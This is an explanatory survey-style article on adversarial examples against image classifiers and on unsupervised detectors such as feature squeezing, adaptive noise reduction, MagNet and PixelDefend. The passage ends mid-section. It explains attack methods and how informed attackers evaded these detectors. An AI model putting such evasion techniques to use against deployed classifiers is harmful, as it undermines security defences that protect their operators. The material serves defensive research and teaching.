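# Unsupervised detection of adversarial inputs: methods, configuration costs and sensitivity to noise

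## What is an adversarial input, and when is a detector unsupervised?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph of a panda that an image-recognition network labelled correctly. They used the network itself to compute a pattern that a person can hardly notice, and added it to the photograph. The network then labelled the image a gibbon, with high confidence.

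Adversarial inputs were a problem before deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that small changes to a message could get spam past a filter. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the same weakness in neural networks in 2014. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls such attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model, "evasion". Poisoning attacks corrupt the model or its data during training.

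One response to evasion is a detector, a program that flags inputs that look tampered with. An unsupervised detector learns only from clean inputs, which no attacker has altered. Such detectors have a reputation for being harder to set up and more sensitive to ordinary noise than detectors that learn from known attacks.

### Classifiers and the size of a change

A classifier takes an input x and returns a prediction vector f(x), which holds one probability for each class. For a picture that might show a cat, a dog or a fox, the vector could be (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The predicted label ŷ(x) is the class with the largest probability, here "cat". Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example x′ of a clean input x by two conditions:

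d(x′, x) < ε and ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x)

Here d is a distance between the two inputs and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The budget is a proxy for the requirement that a person should still see the same thing. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) states that requirement directly, in a definition where a human annotator must give x and x′ the same label while the model gives them different ones. This is closer to what people usually mean by an adversarial input, but experimenters can't directly measure how different two inputs look to an annotator, so they use distances between pixel values instead.

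They use four such distances, or norms. In a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, one attacker could brighten a single pixel by 20, and another could brighten all four by 10.

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel changed by 20 | Four pixels changed by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 20 | 40 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 20 | 20 |
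| L∞ | largest change to any pixel | 20 | 10 |

The two changes are equally large in the L2 norm, but an attacker with an L∞ budget of 10 could make only the second, and one with an L0 budget of 1 could make only the first. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that a detector works "at ε = 10" unless they know which norm it uses.

An attack's budget also means little unless the dataset is known. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field and compared eight detectors in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a one-step attack with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels cut their classifier's accuracy from 89% to 14%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same attack with a budget of 32 left accuracy at 77%.

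### Six attacks

Most attacks on images start from the gradient of the loss. The loss is the measure of the model's error that training reduces, and its gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the loss.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where L is the loss and y is the true label. Each pixel moves up or down by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The method is fast, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted label will change, and the alteration is often larger than necessary.

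The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) repeats that step many times at a smaller size, clipping the result after each round so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) does much the same from a random starting point within the budget, and attackers can run it under the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. Aldahdooh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 14% accurate under FGSM with an L∞ budget of 8, and less than 1% accurate under PGD with the same budget.

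Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change δ that makes the model choose the attacker's class, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · g(x′), where g falls as the chosen class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and the constant c sets the weight of g relative to the size of the change. A confidence setting fixes how far the chosen class's score must exceed the others. At zero, the altered image sits just across the border between two classes. Higher values move it further into the wrong class but require a larger change, and attackers use them to evade detectors. The attack has L0, L2 and L∞ versions.

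DeepFool also looks for a minimal change. It treats the borders between classes as straight, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the label flips. Wiyatno and colleagues report that its perturbations are five times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ten times smaller on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) works under the L0 norm, which doesn't limit how much each pixel changes. It ranks pixels by their influence on the output and alters only a few.

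### What the attacker knows

All six attacks need the model's gradients, so in their basic form they belong to the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Methods such as Square Attack need only this access. Square Attack tries coloured squares at random positions and keeps those that lower the model's score for the right class.

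The gray-box setting lies between these, but definitions of it vary. Aldahdooh and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who has the training data but not the architecture. Such an attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool others. NIST counts any partial knowledge as gray-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

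An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from their knowledge of the model. An unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector is in use. An informed attacker knows how the detector works and can include its calculation in the attack, so that the altered input both fools the model and evades the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues also describe an intermediate attacker, who knows the type of detector but must guess the rest.

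NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes the attacker's knowledge of any defences. Aldahdooh and colleagues use "white-box" to mean knowledge of the classifier alone, and they assumed throughout their experiments that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Their detection rates therefore apply to attackers unaware of the detector, and an informed attacker could evade detection more often.

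### Flagging an input, and counting the mistakes

A robust classifier should label the doctored panda a panda. A detector only flags the picture, and somebody must then decide what to do with it. Detection was appealing partly because attempts at robust classification kept failing. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner for the point that no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and say that some researchers turned to detection instead. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) now sorts defences into eight categories, one of which is detection.

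Most detectors compute a detection score for each input, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs, and flag any input whose score exceeds a threshold. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes a simple example, a version of feature squeezing. This detector smooths the image slightly, runs the classifier on the original and smoothed images, and uses the sum of the absolute differences between the two prediction vectors as the score. Light smoothing should barely change the prediction for a clean image but change it considerably for an attacked one.

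An engineer can set the threshold without using any attacks. For example, they could hold back 1,000 clean inputs as a calibration set, compute their scores, and place the threshold so that 50 of the scores lie above it. The false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags, is then 5%. Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for 5% with feature squeezing and 10% with two other detectors; the rate in *Provable Adversarial Detection* is 20%. The rate holds only as long as later clean inputs resemble the calibration set. If the engineer calibrated on sharp photographs and rain then gets on the lens, the rate can rise even without an attack.

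The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, but definitions differ on which inputs to count. Many attacks fail because the classifier still labels the altered image correctly. Aldahdooh and colleagues leave those out and divide the number of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags by the number of all successful ones. If an attacker alters 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the classifier, and the detector flags 600 of the 800, the detection rate is 75%. *KoALA* (2025), which introduces a detector of that name, counts only inputs that the detector correctly passed as clean before the attack, and measures the share it flags afterwards. An image that the detector flags both before and after a successful attack counts as a detection under the first definition but is excluded under the second.

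Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports detection rates of at least 98.8% on ImageNet-1k, a version of ImageNet with a thousand classes. It also reports that the false positive rate stays under 55%, even at the budget of 1.0. A service could tolerate a false positive rate near 55% only if it had somewhere to send the inputs it refuses, and the paper assumes such a fallback.

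When attacks are rare, even a modest false positive rate can make most alarms false. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector with a 5% false positive rate raises about 500 false alarms for each attack it could catch.

### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

A supervised detector learns from clean inputs and from adversarial examples that its designers made with known attacks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes one by Lee and colleagues. For each class, they model the activations inside the network as a bell-shaped cloud of points, then measure how far a new input lies from the cloud at each layer. A small classifier combines these distances to decide whether the input is adversarial. The detector is supervised because this classifier learns from both clean inputs and adversarial ones. The designers of an unsupervised detector would have to combine the distances and choose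 the detection threshold using clean inputs alone.

A detector is called unsupervised when it is designed without using attacks. The term is slightly misleading, because unsupervised methods in machine learning generally learn from data without labels, whereas these detectors can use class labels. Deep neural rejection, for example, trains several ordinary classifiers on the outputs of a network's layers and flags an input when the final classifier has too little confidence in any class.

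The line between supervised and unsupervised detectors is not always clear. Someone who fits a detector on clean data but chooses its settings by testing it against FGSM has still used attacks to configure it. Another example is LID, a detector that uses the distances between an input and its neighbours. Aldahdooh and colleagues themselves classify it as supervised, but later cite it as an example of how unsupervised detectors model clean data. *NeuroTrace* (2026) nevertheless still sorts earlier work by this distinction.

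Using only clean data avoids having to guess the attack, which matters because an attacker may use an unpublished method. *NeuroTrace* warns that supervised detectors can be sensitive to how the attack is configured and may do poorly on attacks they have not met. Chyou, Su and Hsu, in *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, say that requiring prior knowledge of attack types is often impractical, but also that existing unsupervised detectors are inaccurate.

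The designer of an unsupervised detector has to assume that attacked inputs are unusual in some measurable way. Detectors such as MagNet and PixelDefend model clean images and look for inputs that don't fit, while feature squeezing looks for unusual behaviour in the classifier. Wiyatno and colleagues report one theory that supports the assumption, which is that adversarial examples work because they lie in regions where natural data are rare. They also report a rival account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks exploit patterns that are fragile but do occur in the training data. If that account is right, there is less reason to expect an attacked image to look unusual. Wiyatno and colleagues treated the question as open.

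### The complaint about unsupervised detectors

In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues name two main challenges, which concern setup and noise. The first is tuning hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses by hand, such as the strength of a blur or the number of layers to monitor. They write that this is "very challenging since it cannot be generalized to all models and datasets". The second is finding features that set clean data apart but do not react to noise or to processing such as compression.

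Neither sentence compares the two kinds of detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues do say that supervised detectors generally perform better against known attacks. But they see no general advantage for either kind in training time or false positives, and they recommend that researchers concentrate on unsupervised methods. The review does not go as far as saying that unsupervised detectors have higher configuration costs and are more sensitive to noise than supervised ones, so that claim needs separate evidence.

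More recent surveys describe the difficulties more broadly. Tekeste and colleagues write that continuous monitoring has difficulty distinguishing harmless data drift from stealthy attacks, which leads to false alarms that wear out security staff. They add that reconstructing inputs in real time slows a system down. Both points are relevant to the complaint, but they concern detection and monitoring in general, and neither implies that training on known attacks would help. Chattopadhyay and colleagues observe that particular defences tend to work against particular attacks and that none works against all of them. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* lists poor generalisation and limited adaptability among the weaknesses of every type of defence.

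*Pulling Back the Curtain*, by contrast, reports that some methods avoid adversarial examples specifically to generalise better and reduce computation. Both claims can hold, because a detector may need little computation to train but a lot of work to find good settings.

The tuning and noise problems also make each other worse. Noisier clean inputs tend to score higher, so an engineer who moves a detector to a noisier camera must raise the threshold to keep the same false positive rate, and a higher threshold lets more attacks through.

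## How does feature squeezing detect an attack?

Feature squeezing measures how much a classifier's prediction changes between an image and simplified copies of it. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) based the method on the observation that images carry more detail than a classifier needs. A pixel in an ordinary colour photograph can take about 16 million values, yet people easily recognise most things in black and white. An attacker can exploit the extra detail, so Xu and colleagues remove some of it with squeezers, which are fixed transformations such as rounding or blurring.

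### From image to alarm

The detector takes an input x and a set of squeezers q₁, q₂ and so on, and works as follows.

1. Run the classifier on x to get the prediction vector f(x).
2. Apply each squeezer to x and run the same classifier on each squeezed copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between the two prediction vectors. This is their L1 distance: sⱼ = ‖f(x) − f(qⱼ(x))‖₁.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the detection score.
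5. Flag x if the score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and fox, and its prediction for an image is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), or "dog". After blurring, the prediction is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), or "cat". The distance between the two predictions is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6. If a rounded copy of the image gives (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), its distance from the original prediction is only 0.1. The score is the larger of the two distances, 1.6. The best detector that Xu and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 had a threshold of 1.1402, so it would flag this image.

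The score ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the fraction of probability that squeezing moves from some classes to others. With a threshold of 1.1402, the detector raises an alarm only when squeezing moves more than 57% of the probability, which rarely happens with a clean image.

Xu and colleagues take the maximum distance because an operator seldom knows which attack to expect. They assumed that different squeezers would undo different attacks, and that the one that worked would produce the largest distance. But taking the maximum also means scoring each clean image by the squeezer that damages it most, which can raise the false positive rate. They set the threshold using clean images alone, at a level that no more than 5% of those images exceed.

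### Three ways to squeeze an image

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to a coarser scale. With pixel values between 0 and 1, reducing to i bits replaces a value v with

q(v) = round(v × (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

At 5 bits there are 32 possible values, spaced 1/31 apart. A pixel of 0.620 gives 0.620 × 31 = 19.22, which rounds to 19, so the squeezed pixel is 19/31, or 0.613. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.625, the product is 19.375, which also rounds to 19, so the change disappears. If the attacker instead raises it to 0.630, the product is 19.53, which rounds to 20, so the squeezed pixel becomes 20/31, or 0.645, and the change grows from 0.010 to 0.032.

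Rounding can remove an attack's changes from most pixels and enlarge them in the rest. If pixel values cover the scale evenly, a change of 0.010 pushes about 31% of pixels over a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 0.032, about three times the original change. The average change is still 0.010, but an attack that depends on a precise pattern across many pixels may no longer work.

Rounding erases most of the attack on images of handwritten digits. Most pixels in an MNIST image are nearly black or nearly white, and reducing the image to 1 bit turns every value below 0.5 black and every value above it white. Changing a pixel by 0.30 therefore doesn't affect its rounded value if it started below 0.20 or above 0.80.

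Classifying only the rounded image would be risky. Xu and colleagues describe an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but 1-bit rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white image the attacker chose. The detector can catch this attack because it compares the predictions for the original and rounded images.

Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Suppose an attacker has set the middle pixel of a 3×3 window to 1.00, and its eight neighbours have the values 0.20, 0.21 and so on up to 0.27. The median of the nine is 0.24, so the bright dot disappears. An average would have kept part of it. The same filter is used in photography to remove isolated black and white specks, and it keeps edges fairly sharp.

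Non-local means also smooths, but it draws on a larger area. It takes the small patch around a pixel, searches a wider window for similar patches, and averages them. Noise tends to cancel out in the average, while an edge that appears in all the patches remains. Xu and colleagues write its settings as three numbers, so 13-3-2 means a 13×13 search window, 3×3 patches and a filter strength of 2. They didn't use it on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

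### What the original experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on three classifiers: a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10, and a MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) for ImageNet. For each attack, they altered the first 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The attackers knew the classifier but did not know about the detector.

The evaluation used eleven attacks. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. JSMA and the three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack each ran twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability. The evaluation left out two combinations of attack and dataset. DeepFool made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA needed more memory on ImageNet than the test machine had.

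The researchers added an equal number of clean images, used half the collection to set the threshold, and measured detection on the other half. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the best combination of squeezers flagged. For targeted attacks, it shows the "next class" version.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
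| BIM | L∞ | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞ | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| DeepFool | L2 | not run | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | L0 | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| JSMA | L0 | 100% | 83.7% | not run |
| All attacks, both targets | | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False positive rate | | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

For MNIST the best combination was 1-bit rounding with a 2×2 median filter. For the other two datasets it was 5-bit rounding, a 2×2 median filter and non-local means.

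The overall rates of about 85% depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven are versions of Carlini and Wagner's, which the detector catches almost every time. A test with more FGSM and BIM attacks would have produced a much lower rate. The rates for single attacks also come from small samples of at most 50 images each, excluding any that didn't fool the classifier. The 20.8% for FGSM on CIFAR-10 amounts to about ten detected images. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using clean images, but they chose the combination of squeezers by comparing detection rates across the attacks.

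A short companion paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), covers Carlini and Wagner's attacks separately and reports detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of the altered images that had failed to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues consider this useful because an attacker often needs several attempts, and an operator could notice the early ones.

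### Why small or sparse changes are easier to catch

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the classifier labelled squeezed adversarial examples correctly. On CIFAR-10, rounding pixel values to 4 bits raised accuracy from 0% to 84% for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which makes very small changes to many pixels. Rounding raised accuracy only to 7% for the L0 version, which alters about 2% of the pixels, some of them by more than half of the brightness scale. After such large changes, rounding leaves the pixels close to the values the attacker gave them.

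A 2×2 median filter raised accuracy to 88% against the same L0 attack. An altered pixel usually has unaltered neighbours, so the median comes from them. A detector for unknown attacks therefore needs both kinds of squeezer.

FGSM is harder to detect because it changes nearly every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, so the median filter has no clean neighbouring values to use. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM changes had an average L2 size of 0.86, three times that of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and the 2×2 median filter restored the right label for only 38% of the images. When squeezing doesn't correct the label, the predictions before and after squeezing agree and the score stays low.

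Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM escape detection because they make larger changes than the newer attacks. This explanation fits FGSM but doesn't fit BIM very well. In their own measurements on CIFAR-10, BIM made smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack by both the L∞ norm (0.008 against 0.012) and the L2 norm (0.37 against 0.45). Yet the detector caught 55% of the BIM images and at least 98% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack.

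The difference may come from how far each attack pushes the image past the border between classes. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that reaches a chosen class, so a small disturbance can undo it. BIM can use any wrong class, which is easier to reach, and it keeps raising the loss as far as its step count and perturbation limit allow. The image can end up so far past the border that a slight blur won't bring it back. The experiments did not test this explanation, and Xu and colleagues left the question to future research.

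How large a change the detector can handle also depends on the dataset. FGSM changed pixels by up to 0.30 on MNIST, compared with 0.016 on CIFAR-10. The detector still caught every successful FGSM attack on MNIST, because rounding to 1 bit removes changes of that size from black and white pixels.

Stronger squeezing can make detection worse on photographs. One-bit rounding distorts clean CIFAR-10 images so much that the threshold has to rise to 1.9997 out of a possible 2, and the detector then catches about 1% of attacks. Used alone, a 3×3 median filter detects 49% of attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 84% for the best median filter, which is only slightly smaller.

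### Attackers who know about the squeezers

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an image that fools the classifier and keeps its wrong label after squeezing. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues built such an attack by adding a penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They penalized the L1 distance between the predictions for the original and squeezed images, to push the detection score below the threshold. They reported that the attack succeeded on every image against an early version of the detector.

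Xu and colleagues ran the attack against their final MNIST detector, whose threshold was about a hundred times lower. The attack succeeded for 68% of images when any wrong label would do, 44% when the target was the next class and 24% when the target was the least likely class. Each digit took about 20 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary attack, because rounding gives the attacker no useful gradient and the search has to restart from several random points.

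Many of the successful images no longer looked like ordinary digits, because the attack had no limit on how far it could change a pixel. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less. That low rate probably makes the detector look safer than it is, since an attacker could search within the limit from the start instead of clipping the changes afterward.

Another test made the squeezer unpredictable by drawing the rounding cut-off at random from values around 0.5, instead of always using 0.5. For attacks that could change the image by any amount and accepted any wrong label, the success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cut-offs (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) raised it back to about 47%, but had to make even larger changes. All these tests used MNIST, so they provide little evidence about photographs, where the detector was already weaker.

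### Adjusting the squeezing to the image

The best amount of squeezing differs between a handwritten digit and a photograph. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) set the amount according to the image. They reasoned that an attacker has few pixels to work with in a simple picture, so the changes have to be large, and the filter must be coarse to remove them. In one of their examples, a change that fooled a classifier on a colour photograph had to be magnified at least 50 times before it worked on a digit. A photograph needs a finer filter, because coarse rounding would destroy detail that the classifier relies on.

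They measure how complex an image is by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i, and the entropy of a colour image is the average over its red, green and blue layers. Entropy is 1 for an image that is half black and half white, and 8 for one that uses all 256 levels equally.

The filter rounds pixels to two levels if the image's entropy is below 4, four levels if it is between 4 and 5, and six if it is above 5. It also smooths these last images by averaging each pixel with others in a 7×7 cross around it. For each pixel, it then keeps either the rounded value or the rounded and smoothed one, whichever is closer to the original.

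The classifier labels the original and the filtered image, and the detector raises an alarm if the labels differ. This method needs no threshold, but it ignores how far the prediction moved. Liang and colleagues show a photograph of mixed fruit that the classifier labelled a pineapple with only 20% confidence. Filtering shifted a few percentage points of probability, which changed the label to lemon and caused a false alarm. A shift of that size would have produced a very low L1 score. The operator also has no threshold to raise if there are too many false alarms.

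Liang and colleagues chose the entropy limits, the number of levels and the smoothing filter by testing them against FGSM, so their claim that the method needs no prior knowledge of attacks is only partly true. They then tested the finished detector on other images, and on attacks they had not used in the design, namely DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

It detected 95.00% of 21,673 adversarial examples and flagged 2.13% of clean images, but four-fifths of the test images were MNIST digits. The counts for each test show that it detected 96% of adversarial examples and flagged about 1% of clean images on digits, compared with 91% and about 7% on ImageNet photographs.

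FGSM was again hard to detect. Letting it change pixels by up to 2 brightness levels instead of 1 cut detection on photographs from 90% to 79%, even though the designers had tuned the detector on FGSM. The detector caught all of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ImageNet, which make smaller changes. Liang and colleagues exclude L0 attacks because filtering can't remove such large changes without damaging the picture. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* also concludes that the approach is limited to very small perturbations, and recommends more tests with iterative attacks.

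An informed attacker succeeded against 67% of 1,000 digits, close to the 68% that Xu and colleagues measured with a different classifier.

### Retests on newer models

Researchers still use feature squeezing as a baseline for new detectors, and their results vary widely. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) report some of the best. They used all three kinds of squeezer on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean image, so guessing gives 0.5.

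Feature squeezing detected BIM, PGD, DeepFool and a Carlini–Wagner attack with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.97 on VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 0.81 to 0.97 on ViT-B/16, a transformer. A detector that uses only the classifier's confidence in its original prediction had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.56 on BIM and PGD, because these attacks make the classifier confident in its wrong predictions. The comparison with squeezed copies therefore adds information beyond that confidence. Capelli and colleagues caution that the method depends on choosing filters that suit the attack.

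*Provable Adversarial Detection* shows what can happen without that choice. Its version of feature squeezing uses a single 2×2 median filter. On CIFAR-10, it distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an accuracy of 86% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 74% for PGD and 61% for FGSM, where guessing would give about 50%. The attacks rank in the same order as in the 2017 results. Accuracy was only 51% for an attack that changes individual pixels, which is more surprising because a median filter should remove that kind of change best.

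On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 2 brightness levels, *KoALA* reports that feature squeezing flagged all PGD examples, 5% of FGSM examples and 14% of Carlini–Wagner examples. The FGSM figure is no surprise, but the Carlini–Wagner figure is harder to reconcile with the original results, in which Xu and colleagues caught nearly every such example on the same dataset. The comparison lists no false positive rate for feature squeezing, so readers can't tell whether a stricter threshold explains the gap.

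The false positive rate matters even more in *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), which allowed only one false alarm per thousand clean images. The test used CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text labels. Wan and Yang set the thresholds on 50,000 clean ImageNet images and checked them on another 100,000. Under this limit, feature squeezing caught 21% to 37% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack.

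The AUCs can be high despite this because an AUC covers every possible threshold, including very lenient ones, while a 0.1% limit on false alarms puts the threshold above all but the most unstable clean images. Xu and colleagues had aimed for 5%, which allows fifty times as many false alarms. Detection also varied with the kind of picture. With a limit of 0.5% and thresholds set separately for each dataset, the detector caught 54% of attacks on photographs of textures but only 5% of those on photographs of food.

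Some newer detectors also use a transformed copy of the image, but with a different transformation. *Provable Adversarial Detection* introduces a detector that rounds each pixel to a prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. On a scale of 0 to 100, a pixel of 38 becomes either 37 or 41, and an attacker who doesn't know the bit can't tell which. The detector compares the image's nearest neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours in the network's internal representation, and a trained classifier uses the mismatch to classify the image as adversarial or not.

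According to the paper, at the finer scale of 0 to 10,000, this rounding can remove changes of at most about 0.0018, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image. Rounding therefore doesn't fully remove most attacks, and the detector checks for the inconsistency that remains. Its accuracy was at least 95% on 12 of 13 attacks, but fell to between 84% and 90% against attackers who knew the method but not the secret bits.

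Test-time padding (TTP), a simpler related method, adds a border around the image and measures how the model responds. In Wan and Yang's test, with the same limit of one false alarm per thousand, TTP caught 96% of the examples from a 40-step PGD attack, while feature squeezing caught 21%. TTP's detection rate dropped to 59% against a PGD variant that optimizes a different loss.

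## How do generative models detect an attack?

Feature squeezing measures how a classifier reacts when an image loses some detail. Other detectors examine the image itself using a generative model, a network trained on clean data either to reproduce its inputs or to estimate how probable they are. They flag inputs that the model reproduces badly or gives a low probability.

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Images of real things occupy a thin region of the space of all images, and researchers call this region the data manifold. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient has no reason to stay in that region, so an attacked image should end up slightly outside it. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) call this the "off-manifold" conjecture in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* and note that Gilmer and colleagues have challenged it with an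 artificial dataset of spheres.

### Reconstruction error in MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, estimate an image's distance from the manifold with an autoencoder. This network has two halves: an encoder turns the image into an internal code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training on clean images makes the output as close as possible to the input. The network should then copy new clean images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detection score is the reconstruction error,

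E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output and p is the choice of norm. On MNIST, Meng and Chen run one detector with the L1 norm and one with the L2 norm, which gives more weight to a few large differences. MagNet rejects an image if either detector flags it.

Each threshold is calibrated on 5,000 clean images to allow 0.1% false positives for each MNIST detector and 0.5% for the reconstruction detector on CIFAR-10. At 0.1%, the threshold depends on the roughly five clean digits that the autoencoder reconstructs worst.

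Small perturbations stay below the detection threshold because autoencoders reconstruct even clean images imperfectly, and the threshold has to allow for that error. Suppose a clean photograph has an L2 error of 1.0 and the threshold is 1.5. An attacker adds a change with an L2 size of 0.3, about the average that Xu and colleagues measured for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10. Even if the autoencoder removes the whole change and produces the same output as before, the error can't exceed 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. It will usually be much lower. If the change is unrelated to the existing error, the total is about √(1.0² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04. If the autoencoder copies part of the change into its output, the error rises even less.

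A more accurate autoencoder would reconstruct clean images with less error, making the extra error from an attack easier to detect, but a network that copies fine detail well may copy the attack too. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added random noise to the training images and trained the network to return the originals, so that it would learn to remove small disturbances.

MagNet has two further parts to deal with small changes. A second kind of detector compares the classifier's predictions for the image and for its reconstruction. A "reformer" passes the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the original. An attacked image that no detector flags may still get the right label, because the autoencoder has moved it closer to the manifold.

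Meng and Chen tested MagNet in ten attack settings in which the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. They counted MagNet as correct if it either rejected the altered image or labelled it correctly. By that measure, it was correct on at least 99% of altered images in nine of the ten MNIST tests, and on 92% in the tenth, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. On CIFAR-10 the results ranged from 76% to 100%. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

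These figures include images that the reformer corrected and images that never fooled the classifier, so they aren't detection rates. The weakest FGSM attack on MNIST left the undefended classifier 96.8% accurate, so MagNet's perfect result there needed very little detection.

Meng and Chen found that MagNet was less effective against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10 at intermediate confidence settings than at low or high ones. The size of the change to the images explains this dip. The reformer corrects most low-confidence images, which lie close to the manifold, and the detectors catch high-confidence images, which lie far from it. At intermediate confidence, the changes can be too large for the reformer to correct but too small for the detectors to catch, although MagNet still corrected or detected more than 80% of these images.

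Attackers who knew the autoencoder did far better. When Meng and Chen let Carlini and Wagner's attack work through the reformer, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.1%. They then trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each test, which raised accuracy to about 81%. MagNet still failed the one time in eight that it picked the autoencoder the attacker had prepared for, but it classified about 92% of images correctly the rest of the time. Meng and Chen did not try an attack on all eight autoencoders at once. They also removed the detectors for this experiment, so it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could keep the reconstruction error low.

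### Likelihood in PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, estimate how probable an image is. They use a PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image one value at a time, row by row from the top left. The probability of the whole image X is the product of these predictions:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Each factor is the probability the network assigns to the actual value, given all the earlier ones. In a patch of clear sky, the next value is easy to predict, so its factor is large. A speck that doesn't fit its surroundings has a small factor and can also make later values harder to predict.

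A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so the product is extremely small. Researchers therefore use bits per dimension:

BPD(X) = −log₂ p(X) / 3,072

An image has 3 bits per dimension when the network gives its actual values a geometric mean probability of 1/8. If an attack raises the bits per dimension from 3.00 to 3.01, an image of 3,072 values becomes 2^30.72, or about 1.8 billion, times less probable. Likelihood can therefore reveal changes too faint for a person to see, because their effects add up over thousands of values.

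Clean images also differ from one another in likelihood, so a raw value means little. Song and colleagues rank the new image among the N training images instead. If T of those are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

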